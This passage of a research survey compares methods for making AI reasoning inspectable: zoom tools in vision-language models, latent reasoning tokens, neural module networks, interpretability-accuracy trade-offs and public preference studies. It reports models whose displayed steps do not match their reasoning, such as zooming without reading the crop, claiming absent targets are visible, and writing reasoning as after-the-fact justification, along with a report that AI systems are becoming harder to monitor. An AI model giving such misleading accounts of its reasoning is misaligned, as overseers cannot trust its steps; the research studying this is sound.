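| Pixel Reasoner | 82.5 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 41.4 |
| CodeV | 80.6 | 77.7 | 96.3 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 94.2 |

The tool raised accuracy by at most about 3 points and sometimes lowered it. The paper's main text reports tool use above 94% for all three models, but its detailed results support this only for DeepEyes and CodeV. Those two models zoom in nearly every response, but zooming does little to improve their answers.

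Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model every ten steps. Its accuracy on V\* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so much of what it learned was how to answer without the tool. Over the same period, the share of absent targets that it reported as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%.

Results from Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained DeepEyes's base model on the same questions with text reasoning only, and it scored 88.5% on V\*, compared with 90.1% for DeepEyes in their own tests. The gap was much larger on HR-Bench 8K, 60.8% against 72.6%, and they concluded that zooming is essential for fine detail. But the base model had scored 65.3% on HR-Bench 8K before any of this training, so something other than the missing tool may have lowered the text-only model's score. DeepEyes scored 69.5% on that test with its tool removed.

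### Choosing questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues suspect that decorative zooming, in which the model crops the image but ignores the crop, comes from training questions that the model can answer without the crop. Suppose attempts that ignore the crop are right 85% of the time and attempts that read it are right 90% of the time. The average rewards are almost the same, so training favors reading the crop only weakly, whereas it would favor reading strongly if the figures were 20% and 90%. As the model gets better at using the whole image, more questions become like the first case.

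Zheng and colleagues had already filtered their visual search questions, keeping those that the model could solve when it had the correct region. But they did this only once, before training. The newer method repeats the check throughout training with the current version of the model. For an image I, a question q and the correct crop V⁺, it keeps the question if

acc(I, V⁺, q) − acc(I, q) ≥ δ

where acc is the share of sampled answers that are correct, without any tool calls. A question that goes from 30% to 80% with the crop gains 0.5. One that goes from 85% to 90% gains 0.05, and a δ of 0.2, for example, would exclude it.

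This rule needs questions whose correct crops are known. The researchers generated them by detecting objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels and having a VLM write questions about their details. For some questions, they blurred or covered the evidence so that the right response was to say the answer couldn't be determined. Of 48,299 checks during training, 22.6% passed, and the rate never fell below 17.9%, so useful questions did not run out.

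They also gave a small extra reward for answering correctly without zooming, but only on questions the model could already answer reliably that way. Without this reward, a model that always zooms might get little practice at answering directly, and the rule would then underestimate what it can do with the whole image.

### How much did the selection rule help?

FaithTwI, the resulting model, correctly recognized whether the target was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it started from. Using the tool raised its score on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5% to 77.3%.

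The selection rule seems to deserve only part of the credit. The researchers retrained the model with different parts of the method removed:

| Version | Crops recognized correctly (%) | V\* (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5 | 90.1 | 77.3 |
| No extra reward for direct answers | 92.6 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| No selection and no extra reward | 91.9 | 90.1 | 71.9 |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5 | 89.4 | 74.6 |
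| No worked examples | 51.9 | 88.0 | 73.3 |

Removing both selection and the extra reward lowered recognition by only 2.6 points and left accuracy on V\* unchanged. Removing the worked examples did far more damage, and the model then reported 96.3% of absent targets as visible even though it still trained on selected questions.

FaithTwI was trained to imitate about 1,000 examples before reinforcement learning. After each crop, the example text describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible. Some examples also show how to recover from a zoom that missed the target. The model had therefore already seen demonstrations of the behavior that the recognition test measures. Only the reinforcement learning stage works without direct supervision of the reasoning process, although Zhao and colleagues present their method as a whole that way.

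These results don't fit well with the idea that easy questions are the main cause of unfaithful zooming. Most of the generated questions failed the selection rule, but the version trained without the rule still read its crops well. Selection may matter more in longer training, since FaithTwI was trained for 40 steps and DeepEyes for 80. Selection also more clearly improved accuracy on the largest images, where adding it and the extra reward together raised the score by 5.4 points.

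Without selection, the extra reward also backfired. The model used the tool in fewer than 1% of its responses by step 24, and accuracy on V\* fell to 86.4%.

### Is there a trade-off here?

FaithTwI is good evidence that readable visual steps need not reduce accuracy. Even against the scores Zheng and colleagues published for DeepEyes, it ties on V\* and leads by 4.7 points on HR-Bench 8K, and its text about its crops is far more reliable. One reason may be that a crop gives the model extra detail, so reading a good crop correctly should help, whereas a predefined module in a neural module network restricts what the system can compute.

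But a model can also be accurate without visibly zooming in. ZwZ-7B, built on the same base model, learned from zoomed images during training and answers without cropping. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it scored 88.5% on V\* and 73.3% on HR-Bench 8K, close behind FaithTwI, and the two were about even on a broader test of real-world images. Liu and colleagues likewise found that more faithful visual steps did not consistently go with more accurate answers. Training for accuracy alone may therefore produce either readable or opaque steps.

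Even for FaithTwI, correct recognition doesn't prove that the answer came from the crop, because the model could describe the crop accurately and still answer from the whole image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) points out that a VLM can go straight from its internal features to an answer and write the reasoning as a justification. A stricter test would change the blue slippers to red in the crop and leave the whole image unchanged. If the model still answered "blue", the crop would not have determined its answer.

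## Do hidden reasoning steps raise accuracy, and can they be read?

A person can look at an image crop and judge whether it shows the right object. Latent reasoning replaces crops and written steps with vectors, which nobody can read directly.

A language model normally produces text in a loop. At each position it computes a vector called the hidden state, uses it to pick a word, and takes that word as its next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how a method called Coconut skips the choice of a word and feeds the hidden state straight back:

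written step: xₜ = E(word chosen from hₜ₋₁)

latent step: xₜ = hₜ₋₁

Here hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state at the previous position, xₜ is the next input, and E looks up the vector for a word. A latent token is an input taken directly from a hidden state. After a few latent tokens, the model returns to producing words and gives its answer.

The argument for reasoning in hidden states is that choosing a word discards information. If the hidden state gives one next step a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, a written chain has to commit to one, whereas a vector can in principle carry both. Latent chains are also short, typically around 10 tokens according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), while written reasoning can run to tens of thousands. The drawback is that they leave no written trace. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) notes that latent tokens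 are hard to supervise, inspect or correct because they don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

### Replacing hidden steps with dummies

In a VLM, latent tokens are supposed to do the work of a zoom tool without a tool call. The model outputs a start marker, a short block of latent tokens (often 6 to 12) and an end marker. In the first stage of training, each latent token has a target, usually computed from a crop of the relevant part of the image. Training minimizes

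L = text errors + γ · (average distance between latent tokens and their targets)

where γ sets how much the targets matter.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. They replaced the latent tokens with vectors from an unrelated image, with random noise or with zeros, or removed them and left only the markers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V\*, the test of small details in photographs.

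| Model | Own latent tokens | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Monet | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| LanteRn | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| ILVR | 63 | 61 | 60 | 65 | 46 |

ILVR got much worse without latent tokens but slightly better with zeros, so it seems to need something between the markers, whatever the contents.

Viveiros and colleagues counted a model as relying on its latent tokens only if it did significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of the 18 comparisons across three tests met this standard. V\* has 191 questions, so a benefit of 2 to 4 points, like Monet's, could have gone undetected. The 3,000 questions they used from VisCoT, a dataset that three of the models trained on, are stronger evidence. On those questions, Monet scored 83% with its own latent tokens and 85% when zeros replaced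 them.

Giving the models latent tokens computed from the correct image crop hardly helped either. On VisCoT, LanteRn stayed at 83%, while LVR rose from 73% to 77%, still below the 78% it scored with no latent tokens.

The likely reason is that the model can already get everything in a crop from the whole image. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues covered the relevant region of each training image, so that only the latent tokens carried the missing information. LanteRn then scored 75% with the correct latent tokens and about 60% with dummy tokens. A model can therefore learn to use latent tokens if they carry information missing from the training images.

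Producing good latent tokens is a separate problem. In another test, LanteRn received a shape, a rotated copy of it and a second shape, and had to pick the picture of the second shape rotated in the same way. It got 86% right with the correct latent tokens but only 33% with its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The latent tokens it generated were almost identical from one question to the next.

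### Where do the accuracy gains come from?

Models with latent tokens score higher than the models they started from. In *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63.5% on four visual tests. Ordinary training raised this to 65.8%, and training on the same data with latent tokens raised it to 66.5–67.8%. Most of the improvement came from the extra training, and latent tokens added at most 2 points.

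Guo and colleagues then looked for the source of the latent models' advantage. Changing the contents of the latent tokens moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The advantage itself is no larger than that, so this result alone doesn't rule out a role for the contents. For a more direct test, the researchers took only the questions that a model got right with latent tokens and wrong without them, and deleted everything between the start and end markers. For two of the three methods, 78% to 100% of these answers stayed correct in most settings. The markers may cue the model to respond differently, while the tokens between them contribute little.

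Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached a similar result by setting all of Monet's latent tokens to the same vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and fell by 1 point or less on two other tests. To test whether written steps would do better, they replaced the crops in Monet's training data with written descriptions of what the crops show, removed flawed examples, and trained a model called CapImagine on the result. The table compares CapImagine with Monet and with a version that has one meaningless placeholder token in place of each description.

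| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, full data | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Monet, filtered data | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| Placeholder, filtered data | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| Written descriptions, filtered data | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 |

On the same filtered data, written descriptions scored higher than latent tokens on all three tests. But the placeholder also scored higher than latent tokens, and it accounts for about half of the written descriptions' lead on V\* and all of it on HR-Bench 4K. The results are therefore stronger evidence against Monet's latent training than for written steps.

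Li and colleagues also tested whether CapImagine uses its descriptions. They had another language model rewrite the descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, and accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This shows that the text can determine the answer. Comparing this result with the Monet test isn't fair, because setting Monet's latent tokens to one vector removes information, while rewriting the descriptions adds false information. Deleting the descriptions or replacing them with irrelevant ones would be a closer match.

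CapImagine was about as fast as Monet on V\*, which weakens the efficiency argument for latent tokens. However, Li and colleagues also list slower inference among CapImagine's limitations. They present their findings as a diagnosis of current methods and don't reject latent reasoning in general.

### Making hidden steps necessary

The models above can ignore their latent tokens because they still have the image when they answer. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) introduces CVRR, a system that answers without direct access to the image. CVRR first processes the image and question together, so that the question's vectors pick up visual information. It then runs one layer of the network repeatedly, updating the question's vectors while the image's vectors stay fixed. Before answering, it discards the image's vectors and everything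 computed from them except the final question vectors, so any visual information in the answer has to come through the question vectors.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V\*. Existing latent models fell to about 36–39% under the same restriction, close to the base model's score from the question alone. The repeated steps also contributed to CVRR's accuracy, since a version retrained without access to the image's vectors during those steps scored 12 points lower.

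CVRR's answers depend on hidden steps without a loss of accuracy, but the gain is tiny. The base model scored 79.6%, ordinary training on the same data raised that to 80.6%, and CVRR got one more question right out of 191 than ordinary training did. The design resembles a concept bottleneck with unreadable vectors in place of the concepts, so it guarantees that the model uses its hidden steps but doesn't help anyone read them.

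### Reading steps out of hidden states

Hidden steps may be easier to read in text problems, where researchers know what the intermediate results should be. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Each used six latent tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on arithmetic word problems and on ProsQA, a logic test about which categories something belongs to.

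| Model and task | No steps | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 16.8 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-2, logic | 76.0 | 74.2 | 98.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama, logic | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |

Latent tokens weren't responsible for latent reasoning's best-looking results, which were on logic. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the tokens off early, the models nearly always gave the same answers, even with none left. The researchers then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent tokens, so that all three modes had the same training. On logic, the accuracy of direct and latent answers differed by at most 0.4 points.

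On arithmetic, the original latent models needed some of their latent tokens. But in the models trained for all three modes (direct answers, latent tokens and written steps), compared with the latent mode, direct answers ranged from 5.9 points worse to 2.4 points better, and written steps were 3.5 to 29.3 points better. The original models may have seemed to need latent tokens partly because they lacked training in answering without them, though training for three modes at once could also have weakened the latent mode.

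Dilgren and Wiegreffe read each latent token by running it through the part of the model that normally picks words and listing the ten most likely ones. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The top words at successive positions included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

A search found at least one complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of right answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists weren't so long that they would contain almost any solution. But the search could take numbers from the question as well as from the latent tokens. When it could use only the latent tokens, the rate was still 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% for the other three models. Signs such as "×" rarely appeared, so a reader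 usually gets the intermediate results and has to work out the operations.

They also developed a method for problems with no known solution. It guesses which calculation a latent token represents, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. In the crossword example, changing the number of crosswords to 4 should change the 30 to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a full chain for 93% of right answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% when each step had to pass all three. Verified chains were much rarer for wrong answers, so a missing chain could warn that an answer is wrong.

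These checks change the question without directly editing the latent tokens, so they show that a latent token tracks a subtotal, but not that the model uses it to compute the answer. Both methods also used written solutions in training, which may have made their hidden steps unusually readable. Even so, verified chains were much less common when Coconut used the larger Llama model.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found clear traces of written steps in the latent tokens of models with up to 8 billion parameters. A simple linear formula could convert a latent vector into a good approximation of the hidden state at the end of the matching written step. They conclude that latent tokens guide the reasoning, and deliberate edits to these tokens changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. But removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of answers.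 Replacing the whole latent sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for written steps. Latent tokens can evidently affect an answer, but most answers didn't depend on them, even though the tokens were readable.

### Analyzing a trained network afterward

Models that don't use latent tokens can also reason without showing it, as any network does when it answers in one step. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

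One reply is that this opacity need not last, because researchers can analyze a trained network and may find that modules formed during training. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and found good evidence of such modules.

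For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's importance as

(a − a′) · ∂M/∂a

where a and a′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems and M is how strongly the model favors the first problem's answer over the second's. A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

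The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same area and by 3.0% for tasks in different areas. To check whether these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks in different areas. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points in the same area and 2.0 points in different areas.

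These groups of neurons are much broader than the modules of a neural module network. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code, and the results don't separate finding from filtering or counting. The importance scores are also averaged over many problems, so they describe a task as a whole. If one of these models answers "Reyes" to the question about the longest field goal in the second quarter, knowing that it used its formal reasoning neurons wouldn't reveal whether it overlooked the quarter or misread a distance. That would require knowing what information the neurons passed on for this question, and Han and colleagues leave tracing the flow between groups to future work. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoded subtotals come closer to explaining a single answer, but so far only for arithmetic in very small models.

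## How do people decide how much accuracy to give up for inspectable reasoning?

Researchers can't yet explain most individual answers by analyzing a trained network afterward, so anyone who wants inspectable reasoning usually has to build it into the model. On DROP, leaving out the black-box module lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how much harm errors do, who checks the answers, and what that person can learn from the steps. Some researchers doubt that making reasoning inspectable has to reduce accuracy.

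### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, rather than black boxes explained by a second model. Her main evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or criminal record, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. Having so many inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

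Readable models can end up more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Similarly, on CLEVR, Mascharka and colleagues could see from readable masks that their model's grid was too coarse.

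Her argument applies less well to neural module networks (NMNs). Photographs and paragraphs don't come as a short list of meaningful features, and she accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision. She also assumes that an interpretable model's own explanation is faithful. This is true of three rules that a person can apply by hand, but an NMN's `find` module may also do the filtering meant for `filter`, without the visible steps showing it.

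The measured gap between black-box and transparent methods varies. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the best black-box method beat the main transparent one by less than 5% on average. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both results can occur. They treat interpretability as a restriction on learning: the learner must choose from a set of interpretable models, which is part of a larger set. Its error rate on new cases is then

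error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error that results when limited data leads the learner to pick a worse one. Restricting the set cannot lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set gives the learner fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

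A standard upper limit on the estimation error is roughly proportional to √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples and C measures how many different patterns the set of models can fit. In this illustration, the estimation error equals √(C/m). The full set has C = 100, and its best model has a 5% error rate. The interpretable set has C = 25, and its best model has an 8% error rate.

| Training examples | Error rate, full set | Error rate, interpretable set |
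|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| 27,800 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0% | 8.5% |

Interpretable modules are more accurate than black-box ones when training data is scarce, but less accurate when it is plentiful, because a missing module adds approximation error that more data can't remove. Early results on DROP fit this pattern, since the NMN was clearly ahead of MTMSN only when both had a fraction of the training data.

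A readable model can also be hard to find even if it exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that answers "yes" if at least one of three lists of conditions is fully met. No efficient method can learn such rules in this form unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true. An efficient method can learn an equivalent rule, but that rule may combine thousands of small conditions, drawn from 40³ = 64,000 possibilities when there are 20 yes-or-no inputs. Training an NMN from answers alone is similarly difficult, because the parser may never find a correct program that its modules could run.

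This analysis assumes a fixed dataset, so it leaves out the gains Rudin got from improving the data. It also classifies whole models as interpretable or not, which doesn't fit a system that shows its steps for some answers and not for others.

### The case for accuracy in medicine

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal. If that goal is safer decisions, they could test the decisions directly instead, which is the main argument for putting accuracy first in medicine.

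One view is that careful trials protect patients better than readable reasoning does, and that choosing a less accurate diagnostic system means missing more disease. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Surgeons, meanwhile, harmed patients by acting on a convincing explanation. They long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

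Supporters of readable models and their opponents both cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away the patients who needed it most. Supporters conclude that doctors must be able to see and correct such a pattern. Opponents reply that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care.

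The reply is correct, but readability is more useful than it implies. Testing the network on past records would not have revealed the danger, because its predictions matched those records. A trial that let the network decide admissions would have revealed it, but patients might have died. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem beforehand. However, a readable model still shows only which facts go together, and a doctor could mistake those associations for causes.

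Rudin adds that people often have to combine a prediction with information the model lacks. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this may assume that the score already includes it. In medicine, patients' outcomes depend on how doctors use a system's output, so a less accurate system could lead to better outcomes if doctors make better decisions with it. Testing this requires experiments with doctors, because accuracy scores don't measure those decisions.

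### What do people choose?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. When they did not have to give up anything in exchange, representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of understandable AI decisions at an average of 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5.

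In two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average position was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 among a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, where 0 is the midpoint and negative numbers favor accuracy. The published test statistics imply that both averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. High stakes led people to rate explanation as more important, but also made them slightly more willing to sacrifice it for accuracy. The slider's design may have biased answers toward accuracy, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well it explains itself.

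van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time and more realistic options. They organized two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. The jurors then voted for one of three systems:

| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
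|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors wanted accuracy in medicine because it saves lives and wastes fewer donated kidneys. They thought explanations could help job applicants do better next time and help offenders change, and they saw less need to find the single "best" applicant. Many also worried about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. The witnesses may have contributed to this large contrast. The jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice represented those who would use the systems.

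Two surveys about medical AI seem to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had 1,027 Danes choose repeatedly between systems that differed in six ways. Explanation carried 27.3% of the weight in their choices and performance 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore and found weights of 27.7% for explanation and about 9% for performance.

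The options offered in these surveys explain much of the difference. Every system was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse care than a doctor's to get an explanation. A feature's weight depends on the gap in appeal between its best and worst levels. In the Danish survey, this gap was 1.94 for explanation and 0.59 for performance. Including a system worse than a doctor would probably have widened the performance gap.

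*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) did include such a system in its survey of 3,000 Americans. Respondents were 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose an AI as good as a general practitioner than one worse than a general practitioner. For an AI better than a specialist, the increase over that same baseline was 32.5 points. More than half of this increase came from avoiding a bad system. The remaining 13.4 points were less than the 18.4 points that having a clinician present added. The survey didn't ask about explanations.

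Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* and found that effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 uses of medical AI. Explainability came first in only one study, which had not offered effectiveness as a feature. But only 11 of the studies included explainability, so the review can't show that patients care little about it.

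Outside medicine, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between hiring systems. Job seekers were 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it gave an explanation, and 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%. Wang and colleagues caution against reading these effects as the rate at which applicants would trade accuracy for explanations. Applicants did not value an explanation more when the error rate was higher, which suggests that they may want one for reasons other than catching mistakes.

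These studies help show what people want from an explanation, but they assume the explanation is true. None offered a system whose displayed steps might not match its reasoning.

### Comparing systems

A designer can start by plotting the best available accuracy at each level of faithfulness. The image experiments of Subramanian and colleagues provide enough results for a rough curve. Three versions of Visual-NMN are on it:

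| Version | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 0.11 | 71.2 |
| Graph-count with pretraining | 0.36 | 69.6 |
| Graph-count with pretraining and hidden words | 0.47 | 68.7 |

Graph-count with pretraining is more faithful than each of the other versions and at least as accurate, so those versions are worse choices for anyone who cares only about accuracy and faithfulness. The curve rules them out, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining three to choose. It also covers only existing systems, and a better training method could move it.

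Setting a minimum for one measure makes the choice simple. The second version is the most faithful one with at least 69% accuracy, while only the third meets a minimum faithfulness of 0.4. A minimum makes sense when an outside requirement calls for one. For example, US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, so an accurate system that can't supply them isn't enough. Without such a requirement, a minimum can be arbitrary, since a 69% cutoff would rule out a system with 68.9% accuracy however faithful it was.

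Expected cost puts errors and inspection on the same scale. For N answers, an error rate e and a share c of errors that reviewers catch, the number of errors that get through is

missed errors = N · e · (1 − c)

Suppose a black box gets 8% of 1,000 answers wrong and a readable system gets 10% wrong. Reviewers catch 20% of the black box's 80 errors from their own knowledge, so 64 get through. The readable system lets fewer errors through if reviewers catch more than 36% of its 100 errors. If they catch half, 50 get through.

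Suppose the time needed to check 1,000 chains of steps is as bad as 10 missed errors. Reviewers must then catch more than 46% of errors to justify using readable steps. If each missed error does ten times as much harm, the same review time is only as bad as one missed error, and the requirement falls to 37%. Higher stakes therefore make careful review more worthwhile, but the requirement never falls below 36%. This partly reconciles the two sides of the medical debate, because high stakes favor readable steps only if reviewers can use them to catch enough errors.

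Reviewers can also reject right answers. If reading the steps led them to replace 14 of the readable system's 900 right answers (1.6%) with wrong ones, and they left the black box's right answers alone, the readable system would lose its lead.

### What if the displayed steps are unfaithful?

A chain of steps can look right when the answer is wrong. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors that come with faithful steps, but only 10% of those that come with misleading ones, because plausible steps reassure them. If u is the share of errors with misleading steps, the overall catch rate is

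c = 0.5 · (1 − u) + 0.1 · u = 0.5 − 0.4u

| Errors with misleading steps | Errors caught | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 20% | 42% | 58 |
| 35% | 36% | 64 |
| 60% | 26% | 74 |

Above 35%, the readable system does more harm than the black box, which lets 64 errors through. If misleading steps don't reassure reviewers, and reviewers still catch 20% of the errors that come with such steps, the limit rises to 47%.

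The catch rates here are invented, and there is little evidence that real ones are high. In Hu and colleagues' test, people who saw Stack-NMN's steps were at best somewhat better than chance at predicting whether its answer was right. They weren't experts checking answers in their own field, so a designer would need to measure the catch rate with the actual reviewers. One way is to mix known errors into the answers they check and count how many they find with and without the steps.

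### Readable where possible, labeled where not

A system can use readable modules for the questions they cover, send the rest to a black box, and label every answer that came from the black box.

Suppose the modules in the example cover 700 of the 1,000 questions. The readable system makes 35 errors on those 700 and 65 on the other 300, where it has to run unsuitable programs. The black box makes 50 errors on the 700 and 30 on the 300. Reviewers again catch half of the readable system's errors and 20% of the black box's.

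| Policy | Errors | Errors missed | Answers without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box only | 80 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Readable modules only | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 65 | about 42 | 300 |

The mixed policy does best here because each part handles the questions it is better at. But if the parser also sends 200 of the covered questions to the black box, there are about 48 errors and half of the answers have no steps. The mixed policy then loses about three quarters of its advantage over the readable system.

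Langenfeld and colleagues' system for visual puzzles similarly used programs with language as the fallback, and was more accurate than programs or language alone. An NMN that learns the readable and black-box routes together is harder to get right. The version of Text-NMN with `extract-answer` already shows which answers came from the black box, but its readable modules were less faithful than those of the version without it, so labelling the black-box answers is not enough.

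The parser has to learn which questions the modules cover, for example from sample programs. It could also use the black box only when that raises the estimated chance of a right answer by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the parser would use the readable program if the chances were 0.80 for that program and 0.85 for the black box, but would use the black box if they were 0.50 and 0.85. These estimates have to match how often each route is right. If they are too high for the readable programs, the parser will use those programs for questions they can't answer.

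Designers also need to stop the black box from changing the vectors that the readable modules use during training. Giving the black box its own encoder would do this, but with the smaller BERT it adds about 110 million weights, and comparing the two routes on every question means running both encoders each time. The modules would still need output labels or paired questions to learn their intended functions, because a separate encoder doesn't stop `find` from performing `filter`'s function. Designers should also test the modules' faithfulness and use the side-channel score to check how many answers change when the black box is off.

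van der Veer and colleagues suggest an alternative for medicine, which is to show users the results of a simple model and a complex one side by side. If the two disagree, the user knows that the case needs a closer look. If they agree, the simple model's steps offer a possible justification, though the complex model may have reached the same answer in another way. The cost is a second model to maintain, and Rudin makes a similar objection to explaining black boxes, since people then have two models to troubleshoot.

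Labeling answers that relied on the black box is useful only if people treat those answers differently. A hospital might accept a labeled kidney match from a system that has done well in trials. But a lender that must give reasons would have to pass a labeled refusal to a person, who would decide the case again from the application. This work increases as more questions go to the black box, so how much the lender saves depends on how many questions the readable modules can handle.
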